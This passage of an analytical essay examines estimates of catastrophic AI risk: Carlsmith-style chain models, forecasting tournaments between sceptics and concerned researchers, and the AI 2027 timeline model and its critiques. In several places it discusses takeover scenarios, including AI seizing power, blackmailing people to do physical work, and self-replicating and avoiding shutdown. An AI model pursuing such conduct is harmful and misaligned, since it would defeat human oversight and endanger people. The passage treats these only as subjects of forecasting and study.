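where E is the mean and cov(x, y), the covariance, is positive if x and y tend to be high together. If they are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean of the product is the product of the means, however wide the ranges are. In the example, 50% times 50% gives 25%, exactly as it would if we knew that each step had a probability of 50%.

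The same is true of Froolow's data. The ordinary mean of the 5,000 results was 9.65%, and the ordinary means of the answers to the six survey questions multiply to 9.74%. The small gap comes from a few missing answers. The figures of 18.7% and 1.6% both use the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extra weight to answers close to 0% or 100%. With ordinary means, both calculations give an estimate just under 10%. A funder who trusts the survey and has to decide how much to spend should use that estimate rather than 1.6%.

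Froolow's defence was that the spread matters more than any average, and for some decisions this is right. In one of Froolow's examples, a house seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. Then a builder mentions that houses wired by one local electrician have a 50% chance, while the rest have 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring before buying expensive insurance, but an owner who knew only the 10% figure would have no reason to check.

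The most informative question in the survey was whether people could stop a misaligned system that had begun to take over. On average, respondents gave a 57.0% chance that such a system would disempower nearly everyone, while the self-described experts gave 75.9%. Using the experts' answer to this question in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* raises its estimate from 18.7% to 24.9%. Studying that step seems a better use of money than asking more people for an overall figure.

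The median is also the right statistic when the question is about a typical case. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted to know how likely it is that we are alone in the galaxy. A few scenarios with very many civilisations raise the average number without making it any less likely that we are alone.

Even the mean of 9.65% depends on the assumption that a person's answer to one step is unrelated to their answers to the others, because the simulation mixed answers from different people. Suppose Ann gives 10% to each of the six steps and Ben gives 99%. Ann's overall risk is one in a million and Ben's is 94%, so the average is 47%. Mixing their answers step by step, as the simulation does, gives a mean of only 2.6%. When Froolow kept each person's six answers together, the mean rose from 9.65% to 17.3%.

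Which of these is better depends on whether someone who is wrong about one step is likely to be wrong about the others. That seems likely here, since a person's view of how careful developers and governments are would affect at least three of the premises. The 1.6% was also sensitive to extreme answers. It rose to about 7% when Froolow, at a commenter's suggestion, removed the top and bottom tenth of answers to each question.

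### Changing the steps themselves

Several commenters also pointed out that the simulation changed only the figures, not the six-step structure. Froolow agreed that the structure needed separate work. One commenter guessed that the same survey and method, applied to a model with many routes to catastrophe, would have given a far higher number and been just as misleading.

Another team built an interactive version of Carlsmith's model that lets readers enter their own figures, and it shows how the result depends on the model's structure. With no uncertainty around Carlsmith's original figures, the risk is 5%. As the ranges around them widen, the median falls to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moves. If the model instead assumes that catastrophe happens unless six problems are solved, wider ranges raise the median risk. So the same uncertainty can make the world look safer or more dangerous,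 depending on how we word the premises.

In a second essay, Froolow changed the model's structure by adding time. Carlsmith's premises cover whether each step happens, but the order of events also matters. If researchers find a way to make AI reliably safe before the last step, the catastrophe never happens, and a nuclear war or a pandemic could also come first. Froolow used dates from the same survey to model which of these outcomes would come first, and kept the probabilities of the steps fixed at their averages so that only the timing could affect the result. The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

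The survey's median dates alone don't show the chance that alignment is solved in time. The median respondent expected the catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, which is a few years too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first, and a simulation that draws from everyone's dates includes the cases where they are right.

We shouldn't read the whole reduction as good news. Some of the probability moved to other disasters, and the model treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk completely. Some respondents may also have allowed for future safety research when they estimated the later steps, in which case the model counts it twice. Still, one plausible change to the structure lowered the estimate by about a third without changing any step's probability.

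Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes similar objections to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model, which starts from four ways humanity might survive: technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful systems have goals that spare us, or people can detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom happens only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

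The first objection is that the fourth story, oversight, partly relies on the others. People would probably use AI to watch AI, which won't work if the third story, alignment, has failed. Grossi supposes that half of all oversight methods depend on aligned AI, which cuts the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 25% and raises the risk to 9.4%. (The paper calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) If a third of the methods rely on aligned AI and another third on a ban that has already failed, the risk is 10.4%.

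There may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding a fifth story to cover all of them, again at 50%, halves the original risk to 3.1%. If that fifth story is really four separate ones, each at 50%, the risk drops to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for a figure or even a range, except for a figure that assumes some value for the unknown stories.

The highest of these results is about 27 times the lowest, even though no new knowledge about AI went into the change. This makes 50% a poor way to express having no idea. But Grossi's adjustments are also open to question. The original 50% for oversight already assumed that alignment had failed, so anyone who meant it that way has no reason to lower it. The fifth story also adds unknown ways to survive but no unknown ways to die.

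Grossi's more serious complaint is that such models are linear, meaning they treat each barrier as acting on its own. Suppose a frightening accident leads to a ban and AI research loses its funding, but somebody eventually builds a powerful system anyway. People would then know less about how to control it than if the research had continued. The attempt to put up one barrier would have weakened another, much as the heart drugs did harm by another route. Conditional probabilities like Carlsmith's can include such an effect, but only if the person choosing them has thought of it.

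### Which actions the estimate can support

Carlsmith wrote that the specific numbers weren't the main point, which was that the risk is "disturbingly substantive", and left open what anyone should do about it. Whether the numbers matter depends on the action. For a measure that removes only part of the risk,

break-even probability = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × loss)

Suppose again that the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. The costs and effects below are invented, but they show how differently the same uncertainty affects three kinds of action.

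| Action | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability | Justified at 0.5%? | At 5%? | At 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on detecting power-seeking | 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Holding back powerful models for outside tests | 2 | 10% | 2% | No | Yes | Yes |
| A long worldwide ban | 100 | 50% | 20% | No | No | Yes |

The research is worth paying for at every estimate so far except Carlsmith's lowest. In the forum discussion he gave a range of 0.1% to 40%, and at 0.1% the research only breaks even. Froolow likewise thought that most measures that were good value before the simulation would still be so after it. A bounding argument can therefore support research like this, as long as the lowest plausible risk is above 0.1%.

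Holding models back, by contrast, passes at Carlsmith's 5.1% but fails at 1.6%, which is both Froolow's headline estimate and the result of lowering the probability of every premise by ten percentage points. It passes easily at the simulation's mean of 9.65%. Whether to delay the models would therefore depend on which kind of average we use.

A probability of 12.7% is still too low to justify the ban. Its supporters would have to assign a much higher probability, as Bensinger would, or estimate a much larger loss. Counting all future generations might make the estimated loss a thousand times larger, which would lower the ban's break-even probability to 0.02%. The case for the ban would then depend very little on Carlsmith's premises and mainly on how much the distant future is worth and whether a long ban would also sacrifice some of that value.

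A ban also has to lower the risk, and Grossi's example gives a reason to doubt that it would. Suppose a ban that holds eliminates the risk, while one that collapses increases it by half. The ban then lowers the risk on average only if its chance of holding is greater than one in three. If the chance is smaller, the ban makes catastrophe more likely, whether the risk started at 0.5% or 50%.

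## Forecasters who disagree a hundredfold about extinction

The reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave very different estimates after reading the same argument. The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has twice tested whether people who disagree this much come to agree after talking it through, first in a large tournament and then with 22 people on opposite sides of the debate over AI risk.

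### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts up to about two years ahead. The other 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Participants worked in teams and explained their forecasts in writing. The institute offered bonuses to those who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

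The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The ratio was nearly as large for extinction through nuclear war, at 0.55% against 0.074%, although the gap in percentage points was much smaller.

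The format may have been partly to blame. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates, who mostly used anonymous usernames.

The percentages may also depend on how the institute asked for them. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An institute employee expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants, because the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

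### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the tournament suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a second attempt to get them to do so, with a smaller group, in April and May 2023. The team recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants, mainly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put it above 10%.

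The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's view. By the end, each group could state the other's arguments well.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

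| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's final median was 167 times the sceptics'. Much of that gap comes from the recruitment, which left out people with views in the middle, so the tournament's factor of eight is a better guide to how far apart superforecasters and AI experts usually are. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, and the sceptics' arguments had little influence on them.

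### Searching for a question that would narrow the gap

The researchers also wanted to find questions with answers by 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four. For each question, they gave the probability of a yes and their estimate of the risk if the answer was yes. The researchers then worked out the estimate after a no from

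P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U given not C)

where U is the catastrophe and C is a yes. To rank the questions, they weighted the change each answer would make to the disagreement by how likely that answer was. A question about a shocking event therefore scored badly if nobody expected the event to happen.

The best question they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant. For the pair in the middle of the ranking, the estimates were:

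| Participant | Now | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Concerned | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

A yes would widen the gap between the two participants' estimates, and a no would narrow it slightly. Both think a no is more likely, so the expected gap shrinks, but only by about one percentage point. On the study's logarithmic measure, the question removes about 5% of the disagreement. The concerned participant's estimate is now 115 times the sceptic's, and would be 139 times after a yes or 99 times after a no.

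The arithmetic limits how far sceptics can expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.12% can't consistently expect more than a 0.6% chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 20%, because 0.6% × 20% is already 0.12%. The limit is much looser for concerned participants, who could start at 20% and expect up to an 80% chance of seeing evidence that would lower their estimate to 0.12%. This limit therefore doesn't explain why they expected to learn so little by 2030.

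Other questions mattered to only one side. In both groups, the median forecast was a 5% chance that researchers would find a theoretical solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. If that happened, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would fall to 2%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

Participants even disagreed about whether some evidence would point to more risk or less. Ten of the 22 said they would raise their estimate of the risk if world economic growth exceeded 15% in a year before 2070, eight said they would lower it, and four said they would do neither. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

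### What the two sides disagreed about

The sceptics and the concerned participants mostly agreed that the mechanism was possible. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. One sceptic wrote of vastly superintelligent AI that "of course it will take power", but expected training on human data to give it values friendly to people.

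A few disputes were about the mechanism itself. Some sceptics thought AI couldn't cause extinction without great advances in robotics, which they didn't expect by 2100. Concerned participants answered that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into doing the physical work. If that answer is right, a lack of advanced robots would slow the AI down but wouldn't rule out extinction.

Much of the argument was about how strong the mechanism was. Sceptics accepted that an AI with almost any goal might find power useful, but saw no good reason to think that goals dangerous to humanity were likely. The median sceptic gave the METR question a 1% chance of a yes, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant. Sceptics also stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, but that can't explain most of the gap. On whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median forecasts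 were still 1% for sceptics and 32% for concerned participants.

The two groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10.

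| When at least one bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. Over the whole period, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics 30%. Most of this apparent agreement comes from counting milder harms rather than from extending the deadline, since the ratio between the two groups is already below five in the first row, which has the same deadline as the original question.

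The two groups also expected different harms. The concerned group's median probability of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. The sceptics were more worried about people misusing AI so badly that well-being collapsed, at 4% against 2%. So the sceptics' 30% over a thousand years doesn't mean that they expect the concerned group's catastrophe to happen a few centuries later.

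A disagreement about the burden of proof underlay these differences. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and that long chains of events rarely happen. Concerned participants made the same argument about the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. As with Carlsmith's premises, either outcome looks unlikely when written as a chain of events. Sceptics also wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour before they gave much weight to theory, while the concerned group thought past experience was a poor guide to something so new.

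### How one mechanism can support both estimates

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement, which can form a chain of four steps. The figures below are invented to match the two medians, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI far surpasses people in every relevant way by 2100 | 80% | 30% |
| It develops goals that could lead to extinction | 70% | 10% |
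| It is able to kill everyone | 60% | 20% |
| Society fails to stop it | 60% | 20% |
| All four | 20% | 0.12% |

Both forecasters give every step at least a 10% chance, and their estimates for any single step differ by at most sevenfold. Their estimates of extinction differ a hundredfold only because each forecaster multiplies the probabilities of all the steps, which compounds the smaller differences.

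This also helps explain why no single question could resolve the disagreement. If both people learned that the second step was certain, the sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1.2%, and the other person's would rise to 29%, still 24 times as high. The gap would narrow more if learning about one step also changed the sceptic's view of the others, as it probably should.

People with identical evidence can also give different probabilities because they apply different standards of proof. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one face and might have stars on three others. A person who is asked how confident they are of rolling a star could reasonably say 1/6, counting only the known star, while a person who is asked whether a star could come up might say 4/6, counting the possible ones too.

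If each of the four steps were like that die, the first person would put the chance of all four happening at (1/6)⁴, or 0.08%, and the second would put it at (4/6)⁴, or 20%. These figures are close to the study's medians only by coincidence. The two people know the same things about the die and agree on every step of the mechanism.

Whether the gap matters depends on the decision. One sceptic argued that the policy response to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should be the same as to a 25% chance. With the previous section's invented costs, that is true of research on detecting power-seeking, which breaks even at a probability of 0.1% and so is worth funding even at the sceptics' median of 0.12%, though only just. It isn't true of holding back powerful models for outside tests, which breaks even at 2%. The long ban breaks even at 20%, so even the median concerned participant would have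 no clear reason to support it.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three were about scores on standard tests, and the fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

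| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across all 38 questions, though, the groups were about equally accurate. Experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were more optimistic about technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

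The experts' better forecasts on these four questions are only limited evidence that they are more likely to be right about extinction. On the Olympiad question, they gave the true result 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally could now put 79% of that trust in the experts. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives odds of about 65 to 1, but that treats the questions as independent, and all four results probably reflect the same surprise about how fast AI was improving.

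Suppose this trust carried over fully to the long-run question. Weighting the tournament's two extinction estimates equally gives 1.7%, and giving the experts 79% of the weight raises it to 2.4%. Complete trust in the experts gives 3%, while complete trust in the superforecasters gives 0.38%. So for someone who starts with equal weights, a good record for the more worried group can't double the estimate, but a bad one could cut it by more than three-quarters.

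Accuracy on the short-run questions may not be a reason to trust a forecaster on long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. Faster progress is evidence about when AI will surpass people, which is only the first of the four steps. If it raised the sceptic's figure for that step from 30% to 80%, the overall estimate would rise from 0.12% to 0.32%. Test scores are much weaker evidence about what goals such a system would have or whether people could stop it.

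Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. They suggest this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of being proved wrong soon. That may explain part of the disagreement, but someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it far surpasses people would also make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100.

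More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute also planned to collect predictions about AI progress repeatedly from a panel of experts. Repeated forecasts can show how people respond to news, which may differ from how they expect to respond. In the 2023 study, concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, but a few lowered theirs substantially within weeks, once policymakers started paying attention.

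## The AI 2027 forecast and a result that barely depends on its starting point

The concerned and sceptical forecasters differed by about four centuries on when they expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future. In April 2025 a group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. One of the story's technical supplements, which covers the dates, contains a model simple enough to work through by hand.

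### What goes into the model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when an AI company will first have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of this AI per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power.

The simpler of the forecast's two models extends METR's measurements of AI *time horizons*. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the AI can complete at a given success rate. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. To forecast a date from that figure, a forecaster needs a target time horizon, a doubling time and the shape of the growth curve.

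METR had found the horizon doubling about every 7 months since 2019, but about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of full-time work (about 250 hours), while Lifland chose 10 years (about 20,000 hours) to allow for the limits of METR's measurements.

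Each forecaster put a 45% or 50% probability on exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays the same, and 10% on growth that slows down. They put the remaining 40% or 45% on what they called superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The model then adds a few months for making the AI fast and cheap, subtracts about one month because companies have better AI systems than the ones they have released, and shortens the timeline to account for AI helping with the research. A Monte Carlo simulation with Lifland's inputs gave a median of August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

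### Where the starting point goes

In the superexponential version, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the second takes 4.05. The doubling time has fallen by 0.45 months in 4.5 months, which is a tenth of a month per month, and it keeps falling at that rate. It therefore reaches zero after 45 months. The sum gives the same answer:

time for n doublings = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

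As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months. In general, the limit is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each successive doubling time shrinks, here 4.5 ÷ 0.1. This formula includes neither the starting horizon nor the target. 45 months from March 2025 is December 2028, and by then the horizon has passed every finite length.

Getting from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's 250 hours takes about ten doublings. The table leaves out the adjustments for cost, unreleased models and AI's help with research.

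| Start and target | Doublings | Months if the doubling time is constant | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 250 hours | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes to 20,000 hours | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| A billionth of 15 minutes to 250 hours | 40 | 180 | 44 |

Starting a billion times lower adds more than eleven years if the doubling time is constant, but 15 months if each doubling takes less time than the one before. The last column also helps explain how Lifland and Jurkovic could disagree about the target by a factor of 80 and still both get a median in 2027.

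The limit depends heavily on the two inputs that set it, the first doubling time and the shrinkage per doubling. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the limit would be 90 months, and if it took 20% less, 22.5 months. Raising the first doubling time from 2.5 to 9 months, the ends of its interval, raises the limit from 25 months to 90. The April 2025 model drew the first doubling time from that interval but fixed the shrinkage at 10% in every superexponential run.

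The date in the last column is stable entirely because of the assumption that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before, by the same share each time. The same formula would give the same stability to a forecast of anything else. A result can be insensitive to its starting point for good reasons. A cup of tea left out overnight ends up at room temperature whether it started at 60 degrees or 90, and we can rely on this because people have watched many drinks cool and know how heat flows. But nobody had watched an AI's horizon grow from a week to a year. A sensitivity analysis that varied only the start and the target would therefore make the date look solid without providing any evidence for it.

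### titotal's critique

The fullest criticism came in June 2025, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal. Titotal turned the 10% rule into an equation for the horizon at any date and used it to calculate the horizon in 2030. The result was a complex number, −2542 − 11372i, because the equation reaches infinity before 2030 and is meaningless after that point. Titotal accepted that a formula that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation for a few years, but then there should be some evidence for choosing it.

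A Reddit user had already tried starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median arrival date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, because the exponential runs now needed almost 36 extra doublings, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. That peak came from the superexponential runs, which hardly changed. The claim that 2027 was among the most likely years therefore rested on a part of the model that barely depended on the starting point.

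titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. One was the shrinking-doubling formula, which fitted best with a first doubling of 4.6 months and a shrinkage of 8.4%. In the other, growth speeds up much more gently. Each had three adjustable parameters, and the difference in fit was negligible. By 2030, the first curve gives an infinite horizon and the second gives a few months.

Anyone willing to argue for ignoring some of the points can fit many more curves. Without endorsing any, titotal drew six and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' targets.

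| Assumption about growth | Reaches 250 hours | Reaches 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Each takes 10% less, and AI also speeds up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

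The faster the curve bends upwards, the less the choice of target matters. Under METR's long-run rate, switching between Jurkovic's target and Lifland's changes the forecast by four years, while in the top row it makes no visible difference.

The critique also ran the model backwards. The model's assumption about AI helping with research implied that progress in 2022 had been only about 0.6 times the baseline speed, compared with 1.1 times in 2025. Jurkovic, one of the model's makers, had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%, which is less than the model implied.

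Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their second model. It starts from a guess at when AI will match the best humans on a set of research engineering tasks, then adds time for skills the tasks don't cover. The supplement showed a curve fitted to past scores on those tasks, but titotal found that the code never used the curve and instead took the date directly from each forecaster's judgement. Lifland answered that the curve had informed the judgement, and agreed to make this clearer.

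### What the reply conceded and what it defended

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, traced the strange figure for 2022 to a bug. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and 8.5 times as fast once there is a superhuman coder, they intended a speed-up of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06. Fixing this alone made Lifland's median nine months later.

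They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After they fixed all the bugs and made the other improvements, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. They also apologised for a widely shared graph of the AI 2027 trend, which didn't come from the model and contained a separate bug.

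They had a good answer to the nanosecond test, though. They think the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. If today's horizon were lower, today's doubling time should therefore be longer, falling to 4.5 months by the time the horizon reaches 15 minutes. This would shift the whole curve to the right. Under the 10% rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

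This more than restores the dependence on the starting point. The shifted curve also requires a doubling time for every horizon from nanoseconds to centuries, and METR's data cover a small part of that range.

Shifting the curve would be wrong, however, if the question were whether METR had measured the horizon badly. Suppose the true horizon had always been half of what METR reported. The doubling time would still be 4.5 months, since halving every point on the graph doesn't change its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a later reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), examines how large such errors might be. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as known exactly, but it is an average over a few attempts. When the reanalysis allows for this, a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but none of the variations changed the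 doubling time by as much as 10%.

If the true starting point were lower by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, reaching 250 hours would take about five months longer under plain exponential growth and about two months longer under the 10% rule. So there is some evidence that the result is insensitive to its starting point, at least for errors of this size. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, that could change the doubling time itself.

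Lifland and Kokotajlo also defended superexponential growth, and said they should have given it more than 45%. Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would, by definition, have an infinite horizon. If building such an AI takes finite computing power and research, the horizon has to reach infinity at some point, which steady doubling never does. They also argue that long tasks mostly draw on the same few skills, such as planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes. Once an AI has those skills, extending its horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than extending it from one minute to two.

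titotal had found this hard to believe of current systems, which learn from examples. An amateur with tutorials can do many week-long jobs, but a year-long one needs somebody with years of experience, and there are far fewer examples to learn from.

If the argument from infinite horizons is right, the curve must bend upwards somewhere. But the argument would also fit a horizon that doubled at a steady rate until it reached a year and only then began doubling faster. Lifland's intuition was that the speed-up becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and that the 10% rule is too aggressive below that. He and Kokotajlo kept the rule because they found nothing better that was equally simple. The argument therefore supports an upward bend, but the forecast date still depends on the 10% figure.

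A revision that Lifland made in May 2025 gives an idea of where the model was weakest. Giving the 10% a range instead of a single value moved the median by only one month, partly because the range had values on both sides of 10%, and their effects largely cancel in a median. Changing how the model represents research getting harder as it advances, which replaced part of the model's structure, moved the median by 13 months.

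### The AI Futures Model and a simpler version

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with the AI Futures Model. The new model relates the time horizon to *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and projects how fast effective compute will grow, rather than extending the horizon directly over calendar time. It uses this projection to forecast when there will be an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. Later stages of the model cover AI's judgement about which research to do and the path to superintelligence.

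With Lifland's central inputs, the new model forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model's forecast was January 2027, assuming superexponential growth. The project attributed more of the delay to better modelling than to new evidence about AI. The modelling improved mainly in how it treats AI's effect on the speed of research before AI can do all the coding.

The forecast still includes shrinking doublings, with each doubling of the horizon now needing a fixed percentage less effective compute than the last (the median is 8%). The project's sensitivity analysis found this to be one of the most important inputs. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, noted that it could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. The size of this effect depends on the other inputs. With Kokotajlo's inputs, switching to plain exponential growth delays the automated coder by five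 years, from 2029 to 2034.

Kwa thought the time horizon too poorly defined to pin such an input down, and wrote a model without it. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and the one in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight. Its main equation is

rate of growth of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^a × C^z × S^(1 − b)

where S is the efficiency of the software, L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents a and z set how much extra labour and computing power help, and b sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when f is 50% each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and when f is 99% it gets a hundred times as much. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and never quite reaches 100%.

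The median date for 99% automation is 2032. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, only two inputs make much difference, b and the amount of progress it takes to automate more tasks. Setting b near the top of its range still gives 2034, and the date moves past 2036 only if both inputs are unfavourable. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it down.

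This comes close to a bounding argument, and Kwa deliberately made several cautious choices, such as ruling out superexponential growth in the horizon. But the bound is only as reliable as its ranges, which Kwa describes as "basically educated guesses" taken from other models and from asking around. The model is also hard to test on the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

By Levins's standard, the two models' agreement on the early 2030s is evidence only that the result doesn't depend on the assumptions that differ between them. They share many assumptions. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes Kwa's model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Both use the same kind of law for software progress, and in both, automation rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. If the last tenth of research tasks proved far harder to automate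 than such a curve implies, both models' dates would be too early.

The models do differ over the time horizon and its shrinking doubling times, which Kwa left out, so their agreement is decent evidence that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require the 10% rule or anything like it.

### What the 2026 measurements can settle

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These horizons are for a 50% success rate, and the comparable figure in March 2025 was about an hour. AI 2027 used the 80% horizon, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the two have followed very similar trends.

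We can compare an increase from one hour to 27 hours with what different curves would have given over the same 20 months. The figures again leave out any speed-up from AI doing research.

| Growth from March 2025 | After 20 months (November 2026) | After 40 months (July 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 7-fold | 53-fold |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 22-fold | 474-fold |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 47-fold | 2,200-fold |
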